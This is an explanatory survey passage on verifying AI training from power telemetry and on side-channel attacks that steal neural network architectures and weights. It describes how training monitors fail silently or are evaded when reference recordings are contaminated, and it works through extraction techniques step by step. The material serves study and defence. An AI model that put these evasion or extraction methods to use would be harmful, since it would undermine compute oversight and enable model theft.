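The tracker also covers a limited range of frequencies. The Virginia data centre whose power swings showed up on Dominion Energy's network cycled most often at 0.2 hertz, which is below that range. An inspector could search for slower cycles by using longer frames, but the same recording would then yield fewer frames to compare.

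Measured data could test parts of the simulation. Vercellino and colleagues published H100 recordings sampled fast enough for the tracker, but these came from software interfaces, so they cannot show what signal would reach a meter outside the building.

### The slowest meter that works

Kimpson and colleagues found that, when the operator is not hiding anything, the tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. With 20 readings a second but a one-second averaging window, it fell to 32 percent, because averaging over a full second removes most of a swing near 1 hertz.

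The tracker succeeded with two readings a second because of aliasing, even though half of the simulated range of cadences lies above the resulting Nyquist limit of 1 hertz. A cadence of 1.3 hertz, for example, appears at 0.7 hertz, which is still within the search range. The wrong frequency does not matter because the tracker only has to find a line.

Some meters filter out frequencies above the Nyquist limit to prevent aliasing. Such a meter would remove the faster cadences, so it would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

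Detection also depends on the equipment between the chips and the meter, which can suppress the power swing. In simulations, detection fell to between 45 and 63 percent when this equipment suppressed at least 90 percent of the swing at frequencies around 1.0 to 1.2 hertz. Suppressing half of the swing made almost no difference.

The phasor measurement units that utilities already use easily meet these requirements, but grid control-room readings are too slow.

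### What sets off false alarms

The line tracker detects a regular rhythm in power draw, and training is only one possible cause. Kimpson and colleagues tested this with simulated loads whose cause they knew. They also tried more sophisticated methods, including a random forest, in case the tracker was too crude. Every method mistook at least 97 percent of the traces from each of three other sources for training. These were a repeating non-AI calculation, inference requests that arrived in a regular rhythm, and a power controller that switched back and forth.

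One of the simulated programs performed complete training steps but discarded the new weights each time, so no model learned anything. Its power draw was identical to that of training, and no power meter, however fast, can distinguish the two. Kimpson found the same on a real H200, where the declared-work check flagged every window of a run that discarded its updates.

An inspector is more likely to encounter batch inference, such as a company running a model over a large collection of documents overnight or testing it on thousands of questions. Because the software doesn't have to wait for user requests, it can process one full batch after another, which may produce a cycle much like that of training. Some companies also dedicate groups of servers to prefill, which could show a similar rhythm under steady demand. Kimpson and colleagues raise both possibilities but had no measurements of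 either.

Hardware can produce its own rhythm. In measurements of a single A100, the card's power controller produced a spectral line between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz, which is inside the tracker's search band. The line appeared whenever the load varied, but not when the card was idle or under constant load.

The controller's line should matter less in a large cluster, because controllers on different cards are unlikely to switch in unison and their swings should mostly cancel. With 10,000 cards, the line would be 100 times weaker relative to the training signal than on one card. Kimpson and colleagues also suggest keeping a list of the known lines from each facility's equipment, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments.

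Classifiers that use on-chip readings also raise false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent. If this applied independently to every 30-second window, each GPU that was not training would cause three or four false alarms an hour. The errors would probably cluster instead, with the classifier flagging a few unusual programs repeatedly and most others never. Because the classifier reports a probability rather than a yes or no, an inspector could require a higher probability before flagging a program, but would then miss more training.

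### Checking for undeclared work

In Kimpson's approach, the operator declares everything that a GPU will run, and the inspector records examples of that work. Software then flags any activity that differs from those examples, so no one has to define what training looks like.

In the experiment, the declared work consisted of decode, prefill and idling. Kimpson used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits a set of recordings at random values of random features. An unusual recording has few similar neighbours, so it takes fewer splits to separate from the rest and receives a higher score. Kimpson set the threshold for flagging a window at the score that 5 percent of windows exceeded in a separate set of recordings of declared work. To avoid reacting to a single odd window, the monitor raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows.

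On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The recordings cut four of them short. Kimpson counted the other 188 as detected by the monitor, including 47 that began while an alarm was already active. The median delay for the remaining 141 was three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for most of that time. The test day contained only 28 minutes of decode and no prefill. The monitor raised no false alarms during decode, but the test was so short that the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. The GPU also ran only one small model, with 168 million parameters, whereas a commercial operator would have to declare many models and varying levels of demand.

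A conventional classifier that had learned from examples of training on the same GPU also detected all 188 episodes. It raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of decode and none during undeclared non-AI work. The declared-work monitor was in alarm for 99.8 percent of the time that undeclared non-AI work was running. Those alarms are correct if the rules require operators to declare all work, but an alarm from this monitor is therefore a reason to investigate, not evidence of training.

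Declared windows of permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, which slightly overlapped the range of 0.66 to 0.71 for training and non-AI work. The alarm threshold was 0.629.

The same kind of model can instead be fitted only to data from training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* fitted one to the power readings of a GPU that was training Llama language models. The model scored the training of Qwen, another family of language models, as similar, and inference as clearly less similar. Training ResNet-50, an image classifier, also scored as less similar, and training BERT, an older type of language model, was a borderline case. Such a check could help confirm that an expected language-model run is taking place, but it could miss other kinds of training.

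### When the reference recording is wrong

The declared-work check uses two sets of reference recordings, one to train its model of declared work and one to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson found that mistakes in these recordings can make the check raise constant alarms during permitted work or raise none even during hidden training.

The monitor fails loudly when a declared activity is missing from both sets. Suppose an operator declares decode and idling, but the inspectors record only decode. In Kimpson's test of this case, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time that the GPU was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the inspectors would notice the problem immediately.

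The failure became harder to notice when Kimpson added idling to the recordings used to set the alarm threshold but still left it out of those used to train the model. Because the model had not been trained on idle GPUs, it gave idling very high scores. These raised the threshold from 0.569 with decode alone to 0.786, above the scores of the hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during declared work, so an inspector who looked only at the alarms would have thought it was working perfectly.

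Training that takes place during the inspectors' recordings also causes a silent failure. It raises the threshold if it gets into the threshold recordings, and the model learns to treat it as normal if it gets into the recordings the model learns from. When full fine-tuning made up 7 percent of the latter, the monitor no longer flagged a separate full fine-tuning run, although it still flagged training that adjusted only a small set of added weights. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recording themselves.

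Inspectors can check for silent failures by running a known training job and seeing whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged every window of such a job, while the one with a threshold of 0.786 flagged only 0.17 percent. But a monitor can pass this test and still be faulty. When the recordings used to set the threshold included a small amount of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training but missed the hidden run that most closely resembled declared work. The test job therefore has to resemble the declared work about as closely as hidden training might.

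A correct recording can also be too narrow. When Kimpson used a reference from about four minutes of one decode run, it wrongly flagged 11 percent of the rest of that run and 29 percent of decode on other days. The full reference, from several sessions, wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of decode on the test day. Inspectors would therefore have to visit on several days before they could rely on the check.

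## Can an observer work out the model's architecture?

An observer can often recover most of the architecture of a network that runs on a single device, and in some tests nearly all of it. Almost all of these tests measured inference. One study recovered architectures during distributed training, but it used desktop computers and mostly small image classifiers. Estimates of how much a sensor could reveal about a frontier model's architecture during training still rest largely on reasoning rather than tests.

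### From a trace to a list of layers

Most of the experiments used image classifiers, which are built from a few standard types of layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over a picture, and a fully connected layer combines all its inputs in one matrix multiplication. An activation function, such as ReLU, then applies a simple rule to each output, and a pooling layer shrinks the picture. Hyperparameters are the layers' sizes and settings, such as the number of filters.

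A GPU runs each of these operations as a separate program and normally finishes one before starting the next. Between operations, most of its cores briefly sit idle and the current drops. Maia, Xiao and colleagues used this pattern in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) to reconstruct networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Other attacks that reconstruct unfamiliar networks use different signals but work in much the same way.

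The attacker's software first cuts the trace into segments and labels each with an operation. Maia and colleagues did both at once with a recurrent neural network, which labels each sample using the samples before and after it as context. Simple rules then remove implausible results, such as an activation function that takes longer than the convolution before it.

Other neural networks then estimate each layer's hyperparameters. Their inputs are the length of the layer's segment and the signal's average level in a series of short windows. They also use the next operation's segment, because that operation's workload depends on the size of the layer's output.

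These separate estimates usually don't fit together. One layer may appear to produce 31 channels (one for each filter) and the next to receive 33. The last step therefore searches for whole numbers xᵢ that stay as close as possible to the first estimates xᵢ*:

minimise Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

The solution must also obey rules that hold in any working network. The output of each layer has to fit the input of the next, and the output width of a convolutional layer has to satisfy

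w_out = ⌊(w_in + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1) / s⌋ + 1

Here w_in is the input width, p is the padding added at each edge, k is the filter width, and s is the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at a time. The spacing d between the pixels a filter reads is usually 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. In the example above, the solution would be 32 channels for both layers.

### An invented example

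Suppose a network takes colour pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Its first layer has 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, and pooling then shrinks the picture to 32 by 32. The second layer has 64 filters of the same size, and another pooling layer follows it. A fully connected layer turns the result into 100 scores, one for each thing the picture might show.

Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *DeepTheft*, estimate the number of filters from how much arithmetic a layer needs. For one picture, a convolutional layer takes about

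O = C_in · k² · C_out · H · W

multiplications, where C_in is the number of input channels, C_out the number of filters, and H and W the height and width of the output. The first layer of the invented network needs 3.5 million multiplications, the second 18.9 million and the fully connected layer 1.6 million. In the trace, the second convolution would therefore probably be the longest segment.

Suppose the software estimates that the second layer performs 17.5 million multiplications with 3-by-3 filters. The attacker knows from the first layer that the second receives 32 channels, so C_out = 17.5 million / (32 × 9 × 32 × 32), or about 59. Gao and colleagues round this to the nearest power of two, because designers usually choose powers of two, and get the correct answer of 64. If the layer had 60 filters, the rounding would introduce an error.

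Mistakes can also spread from layer to layer. If the software wrongly identified the filters as 5 by 5, the same calculation would give 21 filters, which rounds to 16. The attacker would then assume that the next layer receives 16 channels instead of 64, and would overestimate that layer's number of outputs.

The trace shows the order of the operations but not how data flows between them. Maia and colleagues point out that the network may never use a convolution's output, even when another operation follows the convolution in the trace. This matters for networks with branches, where a layer's output may skip several layers before the network uses it again.

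### Attacks on a single device

Maia and colleagues placed a 3-dollar magnetic sensor a few millimetres from the power cable. *CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) instead used an antenna two metres away. Gao and colleagues could read an Intel processor's energy counters from a neighbouring software container, so they needed no sensor of their own. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used the power and temperature that a GPU reports to software. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presented the most recent attack, ModelSpy, which also used an antenna and was tested from several metres away and through walls.

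| | Target | Signal and distance | Networks tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | NVIDIA Titan V and other GPUs | Magnetic field, millimetres from the cable | 64 | 40 lists of layers exactly right; on average 12 corrections needed per 100 operations |
| Liang and colleagues | RTX 2080 | Radio emissions, 2 metres | 2 case studies | Main layers recognisable by eye |
| Gao and colleagues | Intel Xeon processor | Energy counters, same machine | 1,152 | 0.25 corrections per 100 layers |
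| Chaudhuri and colleagues | NVIDIA A40 | Reported power and temperature, same machine | 8 public language models, among others | Model family right 89% of the time on average |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer GPUs | Radio emissions, usually 1 metre | 260 | 14 corrections per 100 layers; 94% of hyperparameters right |

A correction means adding, deleting or replacing one entry in the recovered list. Counting corrections is a stricter measure than the share of a trace that the software labels correctly. Xiao and colleagues' software labelled 97.6 percent of time points correctly, but its lists still needed 14 corrections per 100 layers. Long convolutions fill most of a trace, so the software can label nearly every time point correctly and still get many short operations wrong. In Maia and colleagues' tests, the software labelled convolutions almost perfectly, but only 37 percent of the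 samples it labelled as average pooling were average pooling.

The antenna attacks work because memory traffic affects the radio signals that a GPU emits. On the RTX 2080, Liang and colleagues found a signal near 1,700 megahertz from the memory clock. Its strength varied with the memory traffic, much as an AM radio signal varies with the sound it carries. The card deliberately varies its clock frequency to limit interference with other devices, and this blurs the signal. Liang and colleagues measured this variation on a card of their own and then cancelled it, which let them recognise layers even through a 16-centimetre drywall.

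Liang and colleagues estimated hyperparameters from the length of each segment. For one input size, doubling the number of 3-by-3 filters from 64 to 128 lengthened the segment from about 27,500 to 52,800 samples. Other combinations of filter size, stride and filter number gave nearly equal lengths, so an attacker would need recordings of several runs to distinguish them. They describe this work as preliminary and give no overall accuracy.

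Xiao and colleagues automated the analysis and measured how its accuracy falls with distance. On an RTX 3060 Ti, the software labelled 86.7 percent of time points correctly at five metres, but only 42.3 percent at seven. A concrete wall lowered hyperparameter accuracy only slightly, from 88.4 to 85.7 percent. All these tests targeted a single computer. A data hall contains thousands of similar cards that emit at similar frequencies, and an antenna would receive signals from many of them at once.

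Gao and colleagues' result was nearly perfect partly because their target ran slowly. The counters gave only 1,000 readings a second, but the average layer lasted about a second on the Intel processor. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, recording a whole network on a GPU took only 0.12 seconds on average. A counter giving 1,000 readings a second would produce about 120 in that time, and the network may have more than a hundred layers.

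The Energon attack used seven readings a second, far too few to distinguish layers on a fast GPU. Chaudhuri and colleagues instead recorded two minutes of repeated inference and trained software to recognise models from their overall power and temperature. The test recordings came from the same models as the training recordings, so the attack picks a model from a known list. It also identified the number of attention heads (parallel parts of a transformer layer) with 100 percent accuracy. However, the four T5 models in that test each had a different number of heads and also differed in size, so the software could have told them apart by size without detecting the heads.

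Such recognition can still be useful to someone who only wants to know which public model a company runs. Tang and colleagues did much the same for training jobs by identifying the network design from on-chip telemetry. Arefin and Serwadda's sound recordings also worked best on networks the software had already encountered.

### What the attacker must know in advance

Attacks that reconstruct unfamiliar networks still need examples of known layers. An attacker usually collects these by running many networks of known architecture on similar hardware. Xiao and colleagues' test networks were new to the software, but their layer types and hyperparameter values had all appeared in its training data. The researchers say their method has difficulty with unconventional designs, such as filters of even width.

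The hardware also has to be similar to the hardware the software was trained on. When Xiao and colleagues trained the software on one card and tested it on another from the same generation, it labelled about 86 to 92 percent of time points correctly. The average was 70.5 percent across generations. Similarly, Maia and colleagues got 94 percent accuracy on a GTX 1080, which was missing from the training data although closely related cards were included, and 61 percent on an older GTX 960.

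Accuracy also depends on the software that runs the network. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a version trained only on networks running in PyTorch labelled 66.9 percent of time points correctly when the target used TensorFlow, another common framework. Training it on both raised accuracy to 95 percent. A company that writes its own GPU programs would be a harder target, because an attacker could not easily collect examples of them.

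Maia et al. and Xiao et al. also trained the architectures they had recovered, and most classified small pictures about as well as the originals. The recovered designs would therefore be useful to a thief, but similar accuracy doesn't show that they are exact copies. Maia et al.'s four reconstructions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, all scored about 85 percent, while the original scored 82 percent.

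### An attack on distributed training

Dai, Guo and Wang (2024), in *DNN Architecture Attacks via Network and Power Side Channels*, attacked models during training. They used the traffic between computers and power readings from one of them to reconstruct hyperparameters, and report more than 90 percent accuracy.

Two desktop computers with Intel processors trained 20 image classifiers using MXNet, an open-source framework that the Apache Software Foundation retired in 2023. A third desktop acted as the parameter server, which collects gradients and sends back updated weights. The computers used no GPUs and communicated over an ordinary 1-gigabit network.

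The attacker in this study can see the size and timing of network packets and also runs a container on one of the training computers. The container lets the attacker read Intel's energy counters for the processor cores and the memory every 50 microseconds, or 20,000 times a second. Dai and colleagues assumed this access and did not show how to get it. Gao and colleagues got only 1,000 readings a second through the same software interface, so the usable rate may depend on the processor, or many of the faster readings may have been repeats.

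An observer first looks for the forward pass, because its layers run in order and are easier to separate. After receiving its new weights, a training computer sends nothing until the backward pass produces its first gradients, so this gap in the traffic roughly marks the forward pass. The gap is inexact because MXNet starts the forward pass as soon as the first layer's weights arrive, before the rest, and the backward pass starts before its first gradients leave. Dai and colleagues therefore used the memory's power draw to find the true start and end. It shows a raised block for each layer of the forward pass and jumps when the more memory-intensive backward pass begins.

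Within the forward pass, memory power also peaks each time MXNet loads a new layer. Dai and colleagues used these peaks to locate the boundaries between layers, with an average error of 2.45 milliseconds, or about 1.5 percent of a layer's duration. They trained a decision tree to distinguish convolutional from fully connected layers by duration and energy. When they compared layers with equal numbers of weights, the convolutional ones took 200 to 600 times as long, because a convolution reuses each weight at every position in the image.

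The tree was 99.8 percent accurate on five networks it was not trained on. Since 97 percent of the layer recordings in that test were convolutional, always answering "convolutional" would have scored nearly as well. The tree's precision and recall, both about 97 percent, are more informative.

### Reading layer sizes from network traffic

The power trace gives only indirect evidence of a layer's size, but the network traffic reveals it almost directly. MXNet sends each layer's gradients separately, with one gradient per weight, so the attacker can count a layer's weights by adding up its packet sizes and dividing by four bytes per gradient.

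Most layers also have biases, which are extra numbers added to the outputs, one per filter or neuron. If Bᵢ is the number of biases in convolutional layer i and Wᵢ the number of weights, then

number of filters = Bᵢ

filter width = √(Wᵢ / (Bᵢ₋₁ · Bᵢ))

In the invented network, the second layer would send 73,728 bytes of weight gradients and 256 bytes of bias gradients, which correspond to 18,432 weights and 64 biases. Since the first layer has 32 filters, the second layer's filter width is √(18,432 / (32 × 64)), or 3. Unlike the calculation from power, this one doesn't depend on how fast or efficient the hardware is.

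Dai and colleagues looked for runs of empty packets to separate one layer from the next. These runs appear while the next gradients are still being computed. The method works best at the very start of training because, after about two steps, MXNet may begin to group several layers into one transfer. An attacker who starts watching later could see only the combined size of those layers.

The two channels contribute different information:

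| What the attacker wants | Network traffic | Power readings |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the forward pass | Approximate | Start and end |
| Number of layers | Yes, in the first steps | Yes |
| Convolutional or fully connected | Not used alone | Yes |
| Number of filters or neurons | Yes | No |
| Filter width | Yes | No |
| Activation function | Supplies the layer size | Yes, if it lasts long enough |

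An attacker needs both the traffic and the power readings to identify the activation function. Different functions use different amounts of energy for the same number of values, so the attacker has to get the layer size from the traffic before interpreting the power. ReLU often ran too fast to identify. In one extreme case it produced only two power readings, and the attack labelled many of the ReLU functions in the VGG networks "unknown".

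### Where the training attack made mistakes

Small pieces of data caused most of the problems. The attack's size estimates were off by an average of 70 percent for pieces of up to 500 bytes, compared with 1.5 percent for pieces between 500 bytes and about 50 megabytes. It estimated one 64-byte piece at 105 bytes. Biases often take up no more than 500 bytes, and both equations depend on them.

Dai and colleagues reduced such errors by assuming that sizes are usually multiples of 64, which in this case leaves only 64 and 128 as plausible values. The assumption can also create errors. Their ten-layer test network ended with layers of 2,000 and 1,000 neurons, but the attack estimated 1,984 and 1,024, both multiples of 64. It got the other eight sizes right and misidentified one activation function.

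On AlexNet, the attack found every convolutional layer and the number of filters in each. But it gave the first two filter widths as 10 and 3 instead of 11 and 5, and the size of the last layer as 121 instead of 100. It did not recover stride, padding or pooling, so an attacker would have to try the common values.

Other activity on the computer made the boundaries less accurate. When Dai and colleagues ran a busy database alongside the training, the error in the duration of most layers stayed below about 6 percent, but it reached 16 to 23 percent for the short last layer of the VGG networks.

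The attack also cannot recover how the layers of a branching network connect, so it cannot recover the full structure of a transformer, in which each layer's output skips ahead as well as passing to the next layer. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Intel's restrictions on its energy counters could block the power readings. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that containers could still read the counters in a then-current version of Docker, a widely used container system, and reported the problem to its developers.

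### What would change in a frontier run

The network part of the attack depends on MXNet's parameter server. Many current training jobs use all-reduce instead, and software often combines the gradients of several layers before sending them. The total traffic should still show roughly how many weights the model has, but not how they are divided among layers. Software that stores only a slice of the weights on each chip may reveal more, because it gathers each layer's weights separately. None of these studies tested either case.

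Many language models also leave out biases, which removes the most direct sign of a layer's width. An attacker could try to work out the width from the number of weights instead. For example, if a square matrix has 67,108,864 weights, the layer is 8,192 numbers wide. But the attacker would first have to know that the matrix is square.

The only measurement here from a large cluster concerns how engineers divide the work among chips. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a diagnostic tool and tests it on five language-model training jobs with 1,024 GPUs. The test covered traffic from data parallelism, in which chips process different examples and exchange gradients, and pipeline parallelism, in which they hold different layers and pass results along. The tool correctly identified the type of every communicating pair from one minute of traffic records. This reveals part of the training setup but not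 the layers themselves.

Power traces of large runs would need much finer time resolution than a facility meter can provide. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, the chips compute for 0.6 seconds per step. The forward pass takes about a third of that, or 0.2 seconds. If the model has 100 transformer blocks, each takes about 2 milliseconds, so a meter that takes ten readings a second would cover 50 blocks in each reading.

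A faster facility meter would not solve the problem. Blocks that repeat every 2 milliseconds make a chip's power draw oscillate at 500 hertz, but if the chips' timing varied by 1 millisecond, less than 1 percent of that oscillation would remain in their combined power. An observer would therefore need a sensor on an individual card. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe, even at its reduced rate of 39,000 readings a second, would take almost 80 readings per block. Maia and colleagues could separate the signals of several GPUs in one workstation as long as the GPUs' cables were more than 7 millimetres apart.

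Training would help such an observer in one way, because the same layers run at every step and the observer could average many recordings. Maia and colleagues suggest isolating the forward passes and combining the results, but they did not try it. Most language models also repeat nearly the same block many times, so an observer who recovered one block and counted the repetitions would know much of the architecture.

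What one sensor can pick up would depend on how the engineers divide the model among chips. With data parallelism alone, each chip runs every layer, so a single sensor could in principle record the whole sequence. With pipeline parallelism, a 96-layer model split evenly across eight groups of chips would leave only 12 layers on each chip. The observer would need a sensor in every group, or would have to assume that all groups hold the same number of layers. Traffic between groups is another clue, since its volume depends on the number of tokens times the width of the model. But volume alone would not reveal the width, because 8,192 tokens at a width of 16,384 produce the same volume as 16,384 tokens at a width of 8,192.

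Tensor parallelism splits each large matrix across several chips. If eight chips share a layer with 16,384 outputs, each calculates only 2,048, and an observer who didn't know about the split would conclude that the layer was an eighth of its real size. The chips also have to exchange results within each block. These exchanges could add useful boundaries to the trace, or blur it if they overlap with computing.

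Fused operations, which combine several steps in one GPU program, remove some of the drops in the signal between operations. Xiao and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training their software to use combined labels, such as convolution with ReLU, and accuracy hardly fell. This works if the attacker knows which combinations to expect. Language-model software may fuse a whole attention calculation, and a company's private version might not resemble any of the attacker's examples.

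The architecture of a mixture-of-experts model would be even harder to work out, and none of these experiments included one. If each token passes through two of 64 equally large experts, the layer does only two experts' worth of arithmetic per token, so an observer could not tell from the trace of the forward pass how many others exist. Each chip's workload would also vary with the tokens it receives, making segment length a less reliable guide to layer size. The optimiser update might be a better clue, because it normally processes the weights of all 64 experts and should take longer the more of them a chip holds.

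## Can an observer recover weights or training data?

Attackers have recovered weights from small devices that were running trained networks. On GPUs, they have mostly needed a probe within millimetres of the hardware, and they have only reached the first one or two layers. No experiment described here recovered weights while a model was training. There is even less evidence that an observer can recover training data. Power traces from two microcontrollers gave a statistical hint of whether a particular picture was in the training set.

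### Guessing one weight

Correlation power analysis can test guesses of a secret value because a chip's power draw depends slightly on the bits it handles.

Suppose a chip multiplies a known input x by a secret weight w and stores the product. On many simple chips, storing a number takes more power if its binary form contains more ones. The count of ones is called the Hamming weight. An attacker who suspects that w is 3, 5 or 7 runs four inputs, records the power for each, and works out how many ones each guess predicts:

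| Input x | Measured power | Ones if w = 3 | Ones if w = 5 | Ones if w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 19 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

For example, 9 × 5 is 45, or 101101 in binary, which contains four ones. The attacker then calculates how closely each column of predictions follows the measured power:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

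Here hᵢ is the predicted number of ones for input i, pᵢ is the measured power, and h̄ and p̄ are their averages. The correlation r is 0.32 for a weight of 3, 0.95 for 5 and 0.73 for 7, so the attacker picks 5.

A weight of 10 would have fitted the recordings just as well, because doubling a whole number only moves its binary digits one place to the left. More recordings of the same kind could not show which weight was correct.

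A real layer adds up many products, and the chip keeps a running total:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

Each new total overwrites the old one, and the power draw depends on how many bits flip, which is called the Hamming distance. Going from 5 (0101) to 12 (1100) flips two bits. The attacker recovers w₁, uses it to calculate the total s₁, then recovers w₂, and so on through the layer. The attacker can then use the recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next one. This lets the attacker guess one weight at a time, but a mistake can affect later guesses.

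Everything else the chip does adds noise, which weakens the correlation r between the predicted and measured signals. As a rule of thumb, the number of traces needed grows with 1/r², so a correlation one-tenth as strong requires a hundred times as many traces.

### From microcontrollers to GPUs

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues applied the method to small networks of fully connected layers on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit chip and a 32-bit ARM processor. They presented the attack at a security conference the following year as *CSI NN*. One of the networks had hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 neurons. They opened the 8-bit chip's package and measured its electromagnetic field with a probe. They knew the inputs but not the architecture, which they worked out from the same signal. They could count the neurons by eye and recognise activation functions by their duration,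 since ReLU took about 6 microseconds and the more complicated sigmoid about 189.

About 1,000 traces were enough to recover a weight to within roughly 0.01 on the 8-bit chip, and the ARM processor took twice as many. In one case, the attack returned 0.890625 instead of 0.89. An error that small makes little difference to a neural network, though it would make a recovered cryptographic key useless.

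Microcontrollers are easy targets because they perform these multiplications one after another. A GPU performs many at once, and the timing of the multiplications varies slightly from run to run. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, two small NVIDIA computers for cameras, drones and similar devices. They removed the heat sinks and placed a probe between capacitors near the chip.

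The attackers had to know the architecture and the inputs. They also needed an identical device, on which they ran networks with weights they had chosen, to learn when each weight affects the signal. On the Jetson Nano, they extracted 9,564 parameters from two layers of an image classifier that used 16-bit numbers. This took up to 20 million traces, collected over ten days. On the Orin Nano, they extracted 316 8-bit weights from one layer with up to 3 million traces.

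The attack could not recover weights from deeper 8-bit layers because the chip combines four weights in a single operation, so the attacker has to consider 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations instead of 256 values. An attacker who can choose the inputs can avoid this by setting three of the four to zero, but that becomes difficult beyond the first layer.

The calculation is also slow. Once Horvath and colleagues had aligned the traces, extracting one 16-bit weight took six minutes. At that rate, a model with 100 billion weights would take about 1.1 million years, or 114 years if the attacker divided the work among 10,000 processors.

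### Tensor cores and a signal through glass

BarraCUDA targeted a GPU's general-purpose cores, while large models run mainly on tensor cores. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the tensor cores of a Jetson Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network. The attack needed about 100,000 traces on average, far fewer than BarraCUDA, even though the chip ran at a higher clock speed.

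The improvement came from a better prediction of the power draw. A tensor core multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, so Kraken adds up the predicted bit flips from all 16 instead of using just one. It can also combine several moments in a trace when the chip uses the same weight. In one example, combining three such moments identified the weight after just over 10,000 traces. These tests still relied on chosen inputs, with three out of every four set to zero.

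In a separate experiment, Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna 100 centimetres from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with a pane of glass in between. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. They recorded 2 million traces and tried to identify three weights, one from each of three matrices, assuming each time that the attacker already knew the seven other weights in the same calculation.

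The attack ranked 5,106 possible values for each of three weights. It ranked the true value first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. This is far better than chance and shows that some information about weights can be picked up through the air from a metre away. But the attack is far from recovering a whole model, and Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the signal is not yet practical.

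| | CSI NN | BarraCUDA | Kraken, close range | Kraken, 100 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Batina and colleagues | Horvath and colleagues | Horvath and colleagues | Horvath and colleagues |
| Target | Two microcontrollers | Two Jetson computers | Jetson Orin Nano | RTX 4090 |
| Traces | 1,000 to 2,000 | Up to 20 million | About 100,000 | 2 million |
| Recovered | Weights of small networks, to about 0.01 | Up to two layers | One layer | Short lists of likely values for three weights |
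| Attacker's knowledge | Inputs | Architecture and inputs | Architecture and chosen inputs | Architecture, inputs and seven of every eight weights |

Language models convert each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer. This makes them harder to attack, because an attacker can choose the words but cannot set individual inputs to zero. But the attacker may not need every weight. If a company has fine-tuned a public model by training a small set of added weights, only those weights are secret.

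### Whole models without any noise

An attacker who recovers one layer may not be able to recover the rest. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* by simulating an attacker whose perfect sensor shows the exact number of set or flipped bits after every calculation. The team includes three of the researchers behind BarraCUDA and Kraken.

An attacker with this sensor can recover a full key of the encryption standard AES from fewer than ten traces. Neural networks took far more, even though the target was only a copy that classified pictures about as accurately as the original:

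| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Not applicable | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The difficulty of the attack seems to depend more on a network's depth than on its number of weights, which is similar for VGG-11 and ResNet-18. In VGG-11, the attack needed 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. In ResNet-18, it still failed in the second-to-last layer with 200,000 traces, after about 2,400 hours of GPU time that would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

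Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. If the fourfold rise between 8 and 11 layers continued at the same pace, a 21-layer network would need about 2 million traces. But three networks of different designs are a weak basis for such a curve, and none of them was a language model. Qaiss and colleagues think their techniques are unlikely to work on models the size of GPT-3, which has 96 layers, each with several matrix multiplications.

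### Why rounding hides weights

The most common number formats in AI have limited precision, so two different weights can produce exactly the same result. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps about three significant decimal digits, so the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. Neighbouring values are about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1, and about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16.

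Suppose the true weight is 0.5, the next value the chip can store is 0.50049, and the input is 1. The chip multiplies the weight by the input and adds the result to a running total. If the total is 0.25, the two weights give 0.75 and 0.75049, which the chip stores as different numbers. If the total is 8, they give 8.5 and 8.50049, which the chip rounds to 8.5. The same bits then flip for both weights, so even a perfect sensor couldn't distinguish them using that trace.

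The attacker has to wait for an input that produces different results for different guesses of the weight. This takes longer towards the end of a long sum, where the running total is usually larger. In the simulations, the closest wrong guess gave the same total as the true weight about half the time for the second weight in a sum, and nearly always for the last weights in long sums.

Ciphers, by contrast, are designed to scramble data. A small change in the key usually changes many bits of the result, so wrong guesses soon become easy to detect.

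### Why deep layers give less to compare

Correlation power analysis also needs varied inputs. If an input is always zero, its weight never affects the total, so no number of traces will reveal that weight. An image classifier discards detail layer by layer until only the category remains, so the values in its deeper layers tend to vary less from picture to picture. ReLU makes this worse by turning every negative value into zero.

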